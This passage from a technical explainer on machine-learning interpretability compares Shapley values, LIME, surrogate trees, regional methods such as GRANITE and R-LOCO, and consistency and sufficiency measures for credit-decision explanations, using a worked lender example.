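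The same approach can explain a model's errors instead of its predictions. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict how long hospital procedures would take, then deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the later data. The fault was not visible in the model's overall error. When they divided each prediction's error among the features and tracked one room's share over time, they could see when the fault began.

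Many analysts also use mean absolute Shapley values to decide which features to discard. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that when features depend on each other, discarding one can be unsafe even if its mean is exactly 0. The paper's counterexample is a model whose cases all lie on a ring, but a smaller example works the same way.

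Suppose a model has two features and its output is X1·(1 − 4·X2²). The data contain only four kinds of case, all equally common: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). In each of them the output equals X1. To find the Shapley value of X1 for the case (1, 0), the analyst starts from the average output of 0 and adds the two features in each order. If X1 comes first, the analyst averages over all values of X2, half of which are 0 and half 1 or −1, and the expected output falls to −1. If X2 comes first, the expected output stays at 0, and adding X1 raises it to 1. The Shapley value of X1 is the average of −1 and +1, which is 0. It is also 0 in the other three kinds of case, so X2 gets all the credit.

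The error comes from combinations such as (1, 1), which never occur but are included in the average, and for which the model's output is −3. These combinations also distort the PDP, which slopes downwards for X1 even though a higher X1 means a higher output in every case that occurs.

As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling every column of the data separately before computing the values. The impossible combinations then appear among the cases the analyst explains, and the mean absolute value of X1 in this example rises from 0 to 0.5. They prove that after shuffling, the analyst can discard a feature whose mean is 0, and that discarding one with a small mean does limited damage. A feature with a larger mean may still be safe to discard, because its mean could come entirely from combinations that never occur. Shuffling would change nothing for the lender, since its features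 are independent and all their combinations already occur.

### What Shapley values take from other cases

The impossible cases explain only some misleading Shapley values. Amoukou and Brunel object that Shapley values for one case are not purely local even when the features are independent. In their example, the model has six features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. If X6 is at or below 0, the output is X1 + X2. Otherwise, it is X3 + X4.

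In a case with X1 = X2 = 0.5, X3 = X4 = 0.8 and X6 = −0.5, X6 is negative, so the output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and changing X3 or X4 would not affect it. All features average 0, so the average output is 0 and the Shapley values must sum to 1.

What a feature adds depends on whether X6 is already known when it is revealed. If X6 is known, only the first formula applies, so revealing X1 adds 0.5 and revealing X3 adds nothing. If X6 isn't known, each formula has a 50% chance of applying, so revealing X1 adds half of 0.5 and revealing X3 adds half of 0.8. X6 comes before any given feature in half of all orders, which gives the following averages:

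| Feature | Adds if X6 is known | Adds if X6 is not known | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, and likewise X2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| X3, and likewise X4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Revealing X6 replaces the mixture of the two formulas with the first one, which adds half the difference between the known parts of X1 + X2 and X3 + X4. Each of those four features is already known in half of the orders, so the known parts average 0.5 and 0.8, and X6 gets half of 0.5 − 0.8, which is −0.15. X5 gets 0 because neither formula uses it. The total is 0.375 + 0.375 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 1, as it should be.

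The unused features can even outrank the used ones. If X6 were positive in 90% of the population instead of half, X3 would get 0.36 and X1 0.275 for the same case and output. Amoukou and Brunel also question why all sets of features should count, since the model may predict badly from many of them. They think averaging over all sets makes the result less local.

The Shapley value for X6 gives some support to the earlier reply that a Shapley value contrasts the case with a population in which X3 could have mattered. If X3 and X4 were −0.8 instead of 0.8, the output would still be 1, but the Shapley value for X6 would change from −0.15 to 0.65. In both cases, the model doesn't use the other formula because X6 is negative. That formula would have given 1.6 in the original case and −1.6 in the changed one. A person affected by the model might well want to know this, and an explanation restricted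 to the active formula would leave it out.

An analyst can produce such a restricted explanation by comparing the case only with others whose X6 is also at or below 0. The values become 0.5 for X1, 0.5 for X2 and 0 for everything else. They show which variables the active formula used, but they no longer show that X6 selected that formula. Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, also explains a case through a group of cases that the model treats similarly. The choice of comparison group depends on whether the reader wants to know what the model used for this case or how the case differs from the population.

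### Counterfactuals

To find a counterfactual, the analyst searches for the smallest change to the case that would reverse the decision. Carrillo and colleagues recommend counterfactuals because they are simple and help people who want to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Counterfactuals explain the decision itself, so B's house, which affected only the score, appears in no counterfactual for B.

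The analyst has to define "smallest". Under the lender's formula, B would have got the loan if borrowing had grown by less than a third of a unit, or if B had applied as a business. Whether two-thirds of a unit of borrowing is a smaller change than a different type of applicant depends on how the analyst measures distance, not on the formula. An applicant may also be able to make only one of these changes. It helps to offer several counterfactuals and to rule out changes to features that the applicant can't influence.

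Counterfactuals, unlike ICE curves, can't be usefully averaged. To be approved, refused businesses would need more borrowing growth and refused private applicants would need less, so the average change across the lender's refused applicants is 0.

### Simple imitations of the model

LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple surrogate around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that works for any model:

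1. Describe the case in terms a person can understand, such as which words a text contains.
2. Create many variants of the case, for example by removing some of the words.
3. Run the model on each variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks as it becomes less similar to the original.
5. Fit a short linear formula to the weighted outputs and present its coefficients as the explanation.

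LIME's best-known example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right for 94% of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would probably have failed on messages from anywhere else, and no one could have known this from its test accuracy. For text and images, where a model may have thousands of inputs, the main reason to choose LIME is that it gives a short list of the inputs the model relied on.

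The short list also leaves out some features. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) compares LIME with a version of SHAP for tree models on simulated data. SHAP gave a number for every feature present in the case, while LIME did not, and one feature that stood out under LIME contributed little according to SHAP. Lundberg and Lee attribute such differences to the weights in step 4. LIME's developers chose their weights by rule of thumb, but with one particular set of weights the same regression yields Shapley values.

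For the lender, LIME's explanation depends on how similar a private applicant is to a business. Suppose an analyst explains A's score with variants whose borrowing growth varies around 1. If private variants get almost no weight, LIME's coefficient for borrowing growth is close to 3, the slope of A's ICE curve. It falls to 1.5 if they make up a quarter of the total weight, and to 0, the slope of the PDP, if they make up half. Widening the neighbourhood gradually turns a local explanation into a global one, and the output doesn't show when the explanation stops describing A.

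Amoukou and Brunel found the same sensitivity in real data. They trained a model on a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants with 20 features, ran LIME with a standard neighbourhood width and then halved the width. About 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Anyone who uses LIME should therefore try several widths and report the one they chose. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest measuring how well the simple formula matches the model on the variants, since a strongly curved model may have no faithful linear explanation even close to the case. To explain the whole model, they select a few representative cases that together cover the important features and show the reader the local explanation of each.

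A surrogate tree is a small decision tree that imitates the whole model. The analyst runs the model on a large set of cases and trains the tree to predict the model's outputs instead of the true outcomes. The tree's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same decision as the model. People who have to apply or check a policy can follow a small tree from start to finish, which they can't do with a list of importance scores, and the tree can show interactions between features directly.

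A decision tree can represent the lender's policy by checking whether an applicant is a business, whether they own a home, and whether their borrowing growth is above the threshold for that combination. A smaller tree could leave out home ownership and approve businesses whose borrowing grew and private applicants whose borrowing shrank. It would match the lender's decision for 87% of applicants.

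The usual training procedure would find neither of these trees if the analyst limited it to two questions. It builds the tree from the top and at each step picks the question that best separates approvals from refusals. Neither borrowing growth nor applicant type separates them at all on its own, because exactly half of the applicants are approved at every level of growth and in both types. The procedure therefore starts with home ownership. After that, no second question changes the majority decision in any branch, so the finished tree approves home owners, refuses everyone else and matches the lender for only 63% of applicants. The analyst would see from this low fidelity that something was missing, but a reader given the tree without that figure would get the same mistaken picture of the lender as from the three PDPs.

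## Finding groups of cases that the model treats in the same way

The lender's formula, F = 3·X1·X2 + X3, shows that borrowing growth helps businesses and hurts private applicants. When a model is opaque, an analyst can't identify such groups from a formula and has to define them in advance or search for them in the model's behaviour.

### Fixed groups and discovered groups

Fixed groups, such as sexes, regions or products, are defined without using the model. They suit comparisons that someone already needs to make, such as whether the model treats women and men alike. Readers know what the groups mean, and the groups stay the same when the lender retrains its model, so an auditor can compare one year with the next. Britton describes several tools for such comparisons, including one that Google developed to compare slices of the data behind its ad-click predictions.

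Britton objects that the subsets a user picks with these tools may not be the ones the model treats differently. Suppose an auditor divides the lender's applicants by home ownership. Half of each group are businesses, so the partial dependence plot (PDP) for borrowing growth is flat in both groups, as it is for all applicants together.

A fixed grouping can also show a difference between groups that is caused by something else. Suppose 30% of the women and 70% of the men who apply to the lender are business applicants. One more unit of borrowing growth then lowers women's scores by 1.2 points on average and raises men's by 1.2. This difference comes from applicant type. The formula doesn't use sex, so a woman and a man with the same three features get the same score. The difference is still real and may matter legally.

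Discovered groups show which distinctions the model makes, including some that nobody thought to check. However, they may have no obvious name and can change whenever the model does. An auditor can combine the two approaches by discovering the groups first and then counting the women and men in each. For the lender, this would show that most women are in the group whose scores fall when borrowing grows.

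Members of a discovered group, such as the lender's business applicants, can get different outcomes. A rule that covers only applicants with the same outcome would therefore divide the applicants differently.

Before searching for groups, an analyst can check whether any features interact in the model. One measure, the H-statistic, compares the joint PDP of two features with the sum of their separate PDPs. As *REPID* (2022) explains, these differ more when the interaction is stronger. The statistic ranges from 0, when the features don't interact, to 1, when they affect the output only in combination. In the lender's model, it is 1 for borrowing growth and applicant type and 0 for every other pair.

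### Splitting the data where two explanations disagree

The lender's formula comes from GRANITE, a method that looks for groups in which two explanation methods give the same answer. The analyst chooses the two methods. If they are individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves and PDPs, GRANITE compares a feature's effect in one case with its average effect.

Herbinger and colleagues define the disagreement within a group Ω as

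R(Ω) = average over the cases in Ω of Σᵢ ℓ( φ₁(i) − φ₂(i) )

Here φ₁(i) and φ₂(i) are the effects that the two methods assign to feature i, and ℓ turns their difference into a penalty, for example by squaring it. Both methods use only the cases in Ω as their reference population.

For applicant A, the business with a home owner behind it, the ICE curve for borrowing growth is 3 points above its average height at A's own value. The PDP is 0 there, so the squared difference is 9. For an applicant with growth x1, the squared difference is 9·x1², which averages 9 over all applicants. Applicant type adds another 9, and home ownership adds nothing because its ICE curves match its PDP. The total disagreement is 18.

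GRANITE then builds a small decision tree:

1. Take a sample of cases. For every feature and every pair of cases, put one case's value into the other and record the model's output.
2. List possible splits. By default, the method divides each feature's range into 40 bins and considers the boundaries between them.
3. For each split, recompute both explanations inside each half and measure the disagreement that remains.
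4. Keep the best split and repeat the search in each half. Stop when the tree reaches its maximum depth, the disagreement is small enough or a group is too small to divide.
5. Work back up the tree and undo any split that reduced disagreement too little to justify an extra group.

Only step 1 uses the model. With 10 features and 1,000 cases, it requires 10 million outputs, but the analyst can reuse them for every possible split.

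For the lender, the first round of splits gives these results:

| Split | Disagreement left in each half |
|---|---|
| None (all applicants) | 18 |
| Home ownership | 18 |
| Borrowing growth, at 0 | 6.5 |
| Applicant type | 0 |

GRANITE therefore splits the cases by applicant type and makes no further splits. The usual training procedure for a surrogate tree split them by home ownership first, because businesses and private applicants have the same approval rate. GRANITE avoids that mistake because it compares feature effects instead of outcomes.

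The flat PDP for borrowing growth splits into two lines, with a slope of +3 for businesses and −3 for private applicants. Within each group the score is a sum of separate effects, 3·X1 + X3 or −3·X1 + X3, so the Shapley values change too. Applicant B, the private home owner, had a Shapley value of −1.5 for borrowing growth when the reference population was all applicants. When it is only private applicants, the value is −3, and undoing the growth would raise B's score by the same 3 points.

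Applicant type now has a Shapley value of 0 for everyone, because it doesn't vary within either group. Someone who saw only the group explanations could conclude that the lender ignores applicant type, so the analyst has to report the split along with each group's explanations.

### Why removing interactions makes the methods agree

Herbinger and colleagues prove that the result for the lender is an instance of a general rule. The rule assumes that both methods use the same masking, which is the way a method fills in the features it treats as unknown. It also assumes that both explain the same thing, such as a single score. The difference between the two effects of a feature is then

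φ₁(i) − φ₂(i) = Σ w(S) · Δ(S)

The sum runs over every set S that contains feature i and at least one other feature. Δ(S) is the part of the output that arises only from the features in S acting together, and w(S) is the difference between the shares of Δ(S) that the two methods assign to feature i. A PDP assigns none of Δ(S) to feature i, an ICE curve assigns all of it, and a Shapley value divides it equally among the features in S.

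For borrowing growth, the only interaction term is 3·x1·x2. If a group has no interactions, every Δ(S) is 0, and ICE curves, PDPs and Shapley values all agree. An analyst can therefore search for such groups using only ICE curves and PDPs, which take less computation than Shapley values.

When features depend on each other, masking is a second source of disagreement. A model of bike rentals used three overlapping features, since a working day is any day that is neither a weekend nor a holiday. Permutation importance ranked "working day" second because the model relied on it. A conditional version, which shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values of the other features, gave it no importance because the other two features already determine it. GRANITE can also search for groups in which this difference disappears.

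### Tests on bike rentals

The bike-rental data cover hourly use of the Capital Bikeshare scheme in 2011 and 2012, with ten features describing the time and weather. Herbinger and colleagues trained a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, and applied GRANITE to 1,000 cases held out of training. The method found three groups, defined by the hour and whether it was a working day. Predictions peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. In the early morning of working days, every feature's curve was almost flat. The global curves did not show this because they averaged those hours with the rest of the day.

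In a separate test, they found the groups on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data, averaging over five runs. For the gradient-boosting model, the percentages of the original disagreement were:

| Methods compared | Depth 1 (up to 2 groups) | Depth 2 (up to 4) | Depth 3 (up to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curves and PDPs | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Permutation importance and the importance of each feature on its own | 42% | 16% | 6% |
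| PDPs and a version that averages only over cases with the given value | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Permutation importance and its conditional version | 26% | 6% | 3% |

A neural network and a random forest gave similar results, so the groups don't seem to depend on one kind of model.

These percentages probably overstate how well the groups match the model's behaviour, though. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) found that even random splits reduce disagreement. Predictions vary less inside a smaller group, so all the explanations shrink, and so do the differences between them. For example, splitting the lender's applicants at zero borrowing growth reduces disagreement for borrowing growth alone from 9 to about 3.3 in each half. But the PDP is still flat, and the ICE curves for businesses and private applicants still slope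 in opposite directions.

The bike-rental percentages have no random-tree baseline, but Laberge and colleagues compared a closely related method of theirs, FD-Trees, with random trees. They fitted 540 trees to 60 models on six datasets, including the bike rentals. FD-Trees reduced disagreement between explanations significantly more than random trees did. They also reduced it more than ordinary decision trees did, even though ordinary trees shrank the explanations more. Shrinkage is therefore unlikely to account for most of GRANITE's improvement, although only a random baseline would show how much of the fall to 4% it explains.

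FD-Trees also found a grouping that an auditor might have chosen in advance. When a random forest predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, every FD-Tree first separated married from unmarried people. Among older people, greater age lowered the prediction for those who were married but raised it for those who were not.

### Clustering cases by the features they depend on

R-LOCO, short for regional leave out covariates, groups cases by which features matter for them. Amoukou and Brunel describe the following procedure:

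1. Train one model on all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
2. For every case, record how much the prediction error rises when each feature is missing. A model with ten features gives a list of ten numbers per case.
3. Cluster the cases whose lists are similar.
4. Average the lists within each cluster and use the result as the explanation for every member.
5. Assign a new case to the cluster whose members have the most similar feature values.

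An auditor who can't query a system can still use R-LOCO to explain it, by training R-LOCO's models on the system's recorded inputs and outputs. But the result describes those models, which may not behave exactly like the original system. Also, if two features contain overlapping information, a model trained without one can use the other instead, so both may look unimportant.

In Amoukou and Brunel's six-feature example, the output is X1 + X2 if X6 is at or below 0 and X3 + X4 otherwise. For a case under the first formula, leaving out X1 raises the squared error by X1², while leaving out X3 changes nothing. The average R-LOCO scores for the six features are (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3) in these cases and (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3) in the others. R-LOCO can therefore separate the cases by formula and give unused features a score of zero. Clustering the raw feature values works less well, because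 the two groups differ on average only in X6. A small tree describing R-LOCO's clusters split first on X6, whereas one describing the raw-value clusters split first on X5, which doesn't affect the output.

Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on this model and two harder ones. For each case, they counted how many of the features in the active formula each method placed at the top of its ranking, leaving out features such as X6 that only select the formula:

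| Method | Sums | Sums with squares and roots | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true groups supplied | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO clustering raw feature values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| The same importance measure with one group for everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

The test favours R-LOCO because it counts any credit for the inactive formula as an error, while Shapley values give such credit by design. Even so, 41% is surprisingly low. In the first model, a feature's exact Shapley value is 0.75 times the feature's value if its formula is active and 0.25 times if not. Ranking features by their exact Shapley values should find about 80% of the relevant ones. The published 41% may reflect how the experiment estimated or ranked the Shapley values, so the real gap is probably smaller than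 41% versus 97%.

With interactions, clustering by importance loses nearly all its advantage over clustering by raw feature values (67% against 65%). The result was 94% when the true groups were supplied, so the main difficulty is finding the groups. Amoukou and Brunel prove that if one formula applies to every member of a cluster, the importance of features that don't help select the formula depends on that formula alone. If another formula applies to some members, the resulting error grows with their share of the cluster.

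They also tried R-LOCO on real data about diabetes and Californian house prices. The correct explanations for these models aren't known, so the test was to set the highest-ranked features to zero and measure how much worse the predictions became. On the diabetes data, they worsened more with R-LOCO's top features than with those of any other method. On the housing data, R-LOCO did best for the first three features, and FD-Trees did slightly better after that. Simply clustering Shapley values didn't improve on ordinary Shapley values for the diabetes data. The evidence is encouraging but limited, partly because zero may be an unusual value for some features, and unusual values can make a model behave strangely.

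### A model that R-LOCO cannot separate

Amoukou and Brunel give a counterexample, the model X2·sgn(X1), where sgn(X1) is −1 for negative values of X1 and +1 otherwise. The effect of X2 reverses when X1 changes sign. If X1 and X2 are independent and balanced around zero, the best prediction with either feature left out is 0, so leaving out either one raises the squared error by X2², whichever sign X1 has. The cases with negative X1 and the other cases therefore have identical lists of error increases, and no clustering method can tell the two groups apart from these lists.

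The lender's formula has the same structure. Leaving out borrowing growth or applicant type adds 9·x1² to the squared error, and leaving out home ownership adds 1. This gives the list (9, 9, 1) for both A and B, although borrowing growth raised A's score and lowered B's.

Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding to the lists the signed difference between the full prediction and the prediction without each feature. For borrowing growth, this difference is +3 for A and −3 for B, so their lists now differ. But it is also +3 for a private applicant whose borrowing shrank by one unit, and −3 for a business whose borrowing shrank by one unit. The new lists therefore separate applicants whom the interaction helped from those it hurt, and each group contains both businesses and private applicants. The same happens in the original counterexample if X2 is spread evenly around zero, so the remedy works only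 when the values of the feature whose effect reverses are mostly positive or mostly negative.

Unlike GRANITE's split, R-LOCO's lists show where home ownership has a higher importance than borrowing growth. This happens when 9·x1² is below 1, which means that borrowing rose or fell by less than a third of a unit. About 26% of applicants are in this range, and they are exactly the people for whom owning a home decides whether they get the loan. R-LOCO could form a group like this, though the boundary wouldn't necessarily be at a third of a unit. GRANITE wouldn't, because its methods already agree after one split.

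### Other methods

VINE and REPID work on one feature at a time. VINE clusters ICE curves with similar slopes, describes each cluster with a single question and merges clusters whose descriptions are nearly the same. REPID splits the data with a decision tree so that the ICE curves in each group are close to the group's PDP. Running either method on several features may produce a different set of groups for each feature.

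GADGET, the method in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), extends REPID to several features at once. The paper shows that the global PDP is a weighted combination of the groups' PDPs, so the group and global levels agree in sum, as with the lender's slopes of +3 and −3.

CohEx, Meng and colleagues' method, recomputes the local explanations each time the groups change. It starts with randomly chosen group centres, assigns each case to the nearest one and explains each case by comparing it only with its own group. It then changes the centres so that the explanations within each group become more alike, and repeats. In the example of patients described by age and family history, CohEx was the only method tested that found a group for whom family history mattered more. The other methods started from explanations computed over all patients, where age dominated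 almost everywhere.

| Method | What it groups on | How it forms groups |
|---|---|---|
| VINE | Slopes of the ICE curves for one feature | Clustering |
| REPID | Distance between the ICE curves and the PDP for one feature | Tree |
| GADGET | Variation in the effects of several features | Tree |
| FD-Trees | Departure from a sum of single-feature effects, or disagreement between methods | Tree |
| CohEx | Local explanations recomputed inside each group | Clustering |
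| GRANITE | Disagreement between any chosen pair of methods | Usually a tree |
| R-LOCO | Rise in error when each feature is left out | Clustering |

A tree is usually the better choice if the groups have to appear in a report, because its questions define each group. Clustering can find groups that a short tree would miss, but someone then has to work out what the members of each group have in common. These methods all look for groups first, whereas MAME, the method in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, builds its levels together.

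### When groups make an explanation worse

GRANITE works best when a feature's effect changes abruptly. Suppose the lender replaced applicant type with the balance between business and private income, on a scale from −1 to +1, and the slope for borrowing growth then varied smoothly from −3 to +3. If the scale were divided into four equal groups, slopes within a group would still differ by up to 1.5. With eight groups, they would differ by up to 0.75. More groups would match the model more closely but make the explanation longer.

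Herbinger and colleagues met this problem with a simulated robot arm that had eight joint angles as features. GRANITE found eight groups, which required 64 curves, one for each joint angle in each group. They then included interactions between pairs of features in the explanation and searched only for groups without interactions among three or more features, which left four groups. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad group features instead of cases. If the lender treated borrowing growth and applicant type as one feature, every method would give the pair 3 points for A. This avoids splitting the applicants, but doesn't show that growth has opposite effects on the two types.

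Clusters can also be hard to describe. One cluster contains the applicants whose borrowing rose or fell by less than a third of a unit. VINE describes a cluster with one question, such as whether growth is below a third of a unit. That description also includes applicants whose borrowing fell by more than that, so it fits 63% of all applicants, and only about two in five of those belong to the cluster. Britton checks for this by comparing the members of a cluster with everyone who meets its description. An analyst should report how well the two match, because a reader will apply the explanation to anyone who fits the description.

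Small groups make the results unreliable. GRANITE accepts groups of 20 cases by default. If the true approval rate in such a group were 50%, an observed rate from about 28% to 72% would be unsurprising. The search makes this worse because it tries many splits and keeps the one that looks best. Analysts should measure the chosen groups again on cases that were not used to find them.

Groups can change between runs even when they are large. Meng and colleagues ran each grouping method repeatedly on the same bike-rental data and scored how well the groups matched, with 100% for identical groups and 0% for no more overlap than chance. With Shapley values, CohEx scored 44% and a version of REPID scored 100%. With LIME, REPID fell to about 2% and CohEx to 0%, so the stability of the groups depends heavily on the explanation method.

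Some splits are more reliable than others. Every FD-Tree for the bike rentals first separated working days from other days, but the later splits differed. An analyst can repeat the search on several samples and report only the splits that keep appearing. Curves may jump where one group ends and the next begins, for example at nine in the morning. Laberge and colleagues warn that these jumps come from explaining the groups separately, so a reader shouldn't conclude that the model's predictions change suddenly at that hour.

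## Giving a reason that holds for every similar case

A reason can be correct for one decision and fail for the next applicant, as in Rudin and Shaposhnik's example of the short credit history. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) make the same point about "too many accounts open" in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. A refused applicant can find the fault with a single counterexample and no statistics.

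### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues define consistency and sufficiency as probabilities. Suppose a model gives case x the output f(x), and an explanation method gives it the reason e(x). Let x′ be another case, drawn at random from those the model meets in use. Then

consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ received the same reason e(x) )

sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that the reason e(x) is true of x′ )

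Averaging either measure over all cases gives a score for the explanation method as a whole.

The difference matters for refusal letters. Suppose the lender writes only to people it refuses, and gives B, the private home owner, the reason "your borrowing grew by more than a third of a unit". Everyone who gets this letter was refused, so the reason's consistency is 100%. But its sufficiency is only 50%, rising to 100% if the letter adds "and you applied as a private person". A lender that only compared its letters with each other would miss the problem, because people who fit the reason but were approved got no letter.

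Sufficiency also depends on who applies. If 90% of applicants were private, the shorter reason would have a sufficiency of 90%, even though the formula was the same. The longer one would stay at 100% for any mix of applicants. Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar effect when they split census records into two populations with different shares of high earners. Anchors, a rule-based method, had the highest consistency in one population (93%), and SHAP had the highest in the other (89%). They advise against using an explanation method on a population where nobody has checked it.

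### Why trees, Anchors, LIME and SHAP score differently

In a surrogate tree, the reason for a case is the series of answers that leads to its final branch. Each case ends in only one branch, so the people who receive a reason are exactly those who fit it, and consistency equals sufficiency. The small tree that approves businesses whose borrowing grew and private applicants whose borrowing shrank matches the lender for 87% of the applicants in each branch. The reason's sufficiency is 87% for those applicants but only 13% for the other 13%. The average is 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77%, which is lower than the tree's 87% fidelity.

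Anchors, which the developers of LIME published in 2018, searches for a sufficient reason directly. It builds up a list of conditions that are true of the case, generates variants that meet them and runs the model on each variant. It stops when the share of variants with the original output, called precision, passes a chosen threshold. For B, "private applicant" and "growth above a third of a unit" each reach only 50% precision, but together they reach 100%. Dasgupta and colleagues show that precision equals sufficiency when measured on the cases the model is used on. High precision doesn't determine consistency, because Anchors can give different rules to two people who fit the same rule.

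A higher threshold tends to increase a rule's sufficiency but reduce the number of people it applies to. For one person in the census data, Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors with thresholds of 50% and 95%. The rule from the 50% threshold applied to 7,438 people and had a sufficiency of 95%. The rule from the 95% threshold had a sufficiency of 98% but applied to only 1,690 people. Its conditions were no education beyond high school, no capital gains, and a survey weight below a certain value. Statisticians use the survey weight to scale up the sample, so it would be a strange reason to give someone.

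LIME and SHAP produce numbers instead of conditions, and it is unclear which other people a set of numbers applies to. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore assess only the consistency of these two methods. SHAP is perfectly consistent because its values add up to the output minus a constant, so two cases with identical values must have the same output. LIME isn't guaranteed to be consistent, because it can give two cases the same formula when they look alike in its simplified description, even though the model's outputs for them differ. Slopes without a starting point have a similar weakness. The lender could give every business applicant the same explanation, "3 points per unit of growth and 2 points for owning a home", and still refuse half of them a loan.

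SHAP's perfect score is not much use to B, though. Almost nobody else has exactly the same values as B, so hardly anyone could be a counterexample to the explanation.

### Estimating the scores from a sample

To estimate either measure, an analyst takes a sample of n cases. For each case, the analyst finds the other sampled cases that fit its reason (or received it, for consistency) and calculates the share with the same output. The estimate is the average of these shares:

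M = (1/n) · Σ (N_same − 1) / (N − 1)

N is the number of sampled cases that fit the reason, including the case itself, and N_same is the number of those that also have the same output. A case with no match adds 0 to the sum.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of M is at most

4/n + ( Σ p(π) · e^(−(n−1)·q(π)) )²

where p(π) is the share of cases that receive reason π and q(π) is the share that fit it. The second term is large when many reasons are rare. If only one case in 1,000 fits a reason, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no match for it.

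In practice, estimates of consistency can be far below the true value. In one experiment, the same decision tree served as both model and explanation, so the true consistency was 100%. With 2,048 branches, the estimate reached 90% only after 4,300 cases. SHAP's consistency is also provably 100%, but the estimates on six datasets were between 0% and 3% because almost every case had its own set of values. Rounding the values to one decimal place raised the estimate to 95% on the census data but left it at 0% on a chess dataset.

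Dasgupta and colleagues also compared ways of highlighting words to explain a model that classified film reviews. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model had an estimated sufficiency of 71%, compared with 61% for Anchors and 48% for highlighting the first word. Highlighting every word had an estimated sufficiency of 0%, although its true sufficiency is 100% because a review with the same words gets the same output. If every case has a unique explanation, no finite sample can distinguish a perfect method from one that is right half the time. An analyst should therefore report how many cases had no match, because a low score may be due to bad reasons or to too few cases sharing an explanation.

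### Finding the shortest rule without exceptions

A letter that repeated B's whole application as the reason would also have a sufficiency of 100%. A useful reason has to be short and fit many other people. Rudin and Shaposhnik's method searches for such reasons, which must meet three conditions:

1. **Relevance.** The rule is true of the applicant and gives the applicant's output.
2. **Global consistency.** The model gave the same output to every past case that fits the rule.
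3. **Interpretability.** The rule has a form people can follow, in this case a short list of conditions joined by "and".

They call the result a summary-explanation because it summarises the model's outputs without describing how the model calculates them. The method needs only a record of past outputs, so an outsider who can't run the model can use it.

The number of past cases that fit a rule is its support. The search maximises

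w_s · support − w_c · number of conditions

and the analyst chooses the two weights. If w_c is ten times w_s, the search drops a condition unless keeping it gains more than ten supporting cases. The analyst can also set a maximum length.

In B's case, three conditions are available: "private applicant", "home owner" and "growth of at least 1". Suppose the lender's records contain these four approvals, each a possible counterexample:

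| Approved applicant | Excluded by "private"? | Excluded by "home owner"? | Excluded by "growth of at least 1"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, home owner, growth 1 (A) | yes | no | no |
| Business, no home, growth 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Private, home owner, growth 0.2 | no | no | yes |
| Private, no home, growth −1 | no | yes | yes |

No single condition excludes all four, but "private" and "growth of at least 1" together do. The search begins with B's own growth as the threshold because Rudin and Shaposhnik prove that no other threshold can give a shorter rule. It then lowers the threshold as far as possible without admitting a counterexample. With many past cases, the threshold ends up close to a third of a unit, and the share of all applicants who fit the rule rises from 8% to about 18%.

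Finding the fewest conditions that exclude every counterexample is a set cover problem. Set cover is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. To show that finding the shortest rule is just as hard, Rudin and Shaposhnik turn any set cover problem into a search for such a rule. Each item to be covered becomes a past case with the opposite output, and each available set becomes a condition that excludes the cases in it. A fast method for finding the shortest rule would therefore solve set cover quickly too.

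Problems of the size that lenders face are still manageable with integer programming, a kind of optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Let bₚ be 1 if condition p is in the rule and 0 if not, and let d(i, p) be 1 if past case i fails condition p. The shortest rule comes from the following problem:

minimise Σ bₚ, subject to Σ bₚ · d(i, p) ≥ 1 for every past case i with the opposite output

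The constraint requires each possible counterexample to fail at least one condition in the rule. To maximise support as well, the analyst adds a yes-or-no variable for each case with the same output. The variable can be "yes" only if the case meets every condition.

### Results on home-equity loans

Rudin and Shaposhnik tested the method on data that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition. The data describe 9,871 homeowners who applied for a line of credit, with 23 features each. The researchers trained eight kinds of model to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and generated almost 395,000 rules.

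In Rudin and Shaposhnik's 2019 working paper, the rules had 2.14 conditions on average when the search used the original numerical features, and 95% had three or fewer. Each rule covered 1,020 people on average and took less than 30 seconds to find. When they first converted the features to yes-or-no questions, the rules were slightly longer and covered only 778 people on average. Finding the shortest rule then typically took under 15 seconds, but after a minute they had to stop searching for the rule that covered the most people. The abstract of the 2023 journal version also gives the time as "seconds".

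The averages hide some weak rules. Even with the original numerical features, about one rule in ten had a support of 29 or less. Chen and colleagues, whose competition entry paired these rules with an additive credit model, found that allowing extra conditions helps:

| Rules | Average number of conditions | Share with support below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 2.9 | 9.7% |
| Same length, greatest support | 2.9 | 4.7% |
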